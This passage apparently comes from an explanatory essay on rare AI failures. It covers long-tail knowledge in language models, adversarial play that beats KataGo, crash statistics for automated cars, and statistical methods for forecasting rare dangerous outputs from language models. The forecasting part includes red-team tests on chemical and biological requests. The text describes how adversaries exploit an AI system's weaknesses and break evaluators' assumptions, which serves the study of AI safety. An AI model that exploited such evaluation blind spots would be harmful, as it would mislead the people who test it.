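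KataGo's losses don't imply that it lacks a model of Go either. Necessity theorems cover only systems that succeed, and a system that fails may have the same structure. KataGo could contain an accurate model of ordinary groups and an inaccurate one of rings.

### Facts that few documents mention

Researchers can directly compare a language model's accuracy on a case with how common that case is in its training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention the same people, places or things as a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the study found evidence that the relationship was causal. The pattern held across several question sets and training datasets, and for models with up to 176 billion parameters.

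Larger models did better on rare facts, but the study estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to be competitive on questions with little support in the training text. The data-mixing experiments described earlier suggest a smaller but still large increase. In those experiments, a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. If the same relationship held for much larger models, learning facts 1,000 times rarer would take a model about 400 times larger.

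The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that scaling has considerably raised average performance, but failures on rare facts persist. It also lists specialised, cultural and time-dependent knowledge as weak areas, and describes these failures as poorly characterised.

Handling rare facts through retrieval takes fewer resources than scaling up the model. A model with retrieval looks up relevant documents before it answers, and the 2022 study found that this made accuracy depend less on how often a fact appeared in training. A single document can be enough if the search finds it and the model reads it correctly. The system therefore needs a reliable way to find rare facts, which it can learn from searches for common ones, but it doesn't need to store each rare fact in its parameters.

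### Driving in common and rare conditions

Suppose an automated car crashes half as often per mile as human drivers in ordinary weather but three times as often in snow, and that human drivers crash at the same rate in both. If 1% of the car's miles are in snow, its overall crash rate is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 3, or about 0.53 times the human rate. The car prevents many crashes in ordinary weather, but readers can't tell from the overall rate that it is more dangerous than a human driver in snow. A fair comparison must include the crash rate and the miles driven in each condition.

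Fatal crashes are so rare that their rate is hard to measure. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, an automated fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. If only 1% of its miles are in snow, the fleet would have to drive about 30 billion miles in total to show the same for snow.

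News reports of individual failures can't replace these figures as a measure of how often systems fail, because an unusual crash attracts attention and millions of uneventful trips do not. A lack of reports is also weak evidence that a system has no serious weaknesses. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did. Their figures are also selective in one sense, because they trained a program to find failures. The 97% loss rate measures how KataGo does against that program, not how often it fails in ordinary games.

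### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A developer may test a language model on 1,000 queries and later release it to answer billions. With that many queries, even a very rare kind of dangerous answer becomes likely. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates such risks from tests in which no dangerous answer has yet appeared.

Their method uses the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, instead of a single yes-or-no result. Repeated sampling can estimate this probability. When the behaviour is a specific piece of text, researchers can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n,

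−log Q(n) ≈ C / n^k

where C and k are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the curve to larger n.

Suppose one test query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves each time the queries become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, one query in 10,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻², and one in 100,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻¹. Evaluators can therefore use a test of 1,000 queries that never produced the behaviour to predict that a deployment of 100,000 queries will include one that produces it one time in ten.

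Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Some misses were much larger, which raised the average error to a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than just the highest ones.

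The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to score highest, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the pattern holds. The forecasts also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. An opponent who learns from each attempt breaks this assumption, as the Go adversaries did.

### Estimating from inside the model

A second approach estimates how often a model would choose a particular output when its inputs come from a known distribution. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studies two ways to do this. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the output, samples them more often than they would normally occur, and then corrects for the difference. For the one-burner heater, a tester could simulate frost on half of all nights instead of one in 1,000, and count each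 failure as 1/500 of a failure. The heater would fail on about 500 of 1,000 simulated nights, which gives the correct rate of 0.001. But if the search finds no input that produces the output, the estimate will probably be zero.

The second way needs no such input. Just before a language model produces its next word, its internal state is a list of numbers called activations. The method records these lists for a sample of ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts, the first of which points in a direction that favours the rare output. It then combines the first part from each input with the second part from every input and counts how many combinations would produce the output. A sample of 10,000 inputs gives 100 million combinations, so the method can assign a positive probability to an output that never appeared in the sample.

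This works only if the two parts are independent. Suppose the output requires both parts to be extreme, and each is extreme on one input in 10,000. Independence then implies a rate of one in 100 million, but the true rate could be anywhere from zero, if the parts are never extreme on the same input, to one in 10,000, if they are always extreme together. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, identifies the independence assumption as a source of bias. The method transforms the activations so that the two parts are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other unless they follow a joint Gaussian distribution.
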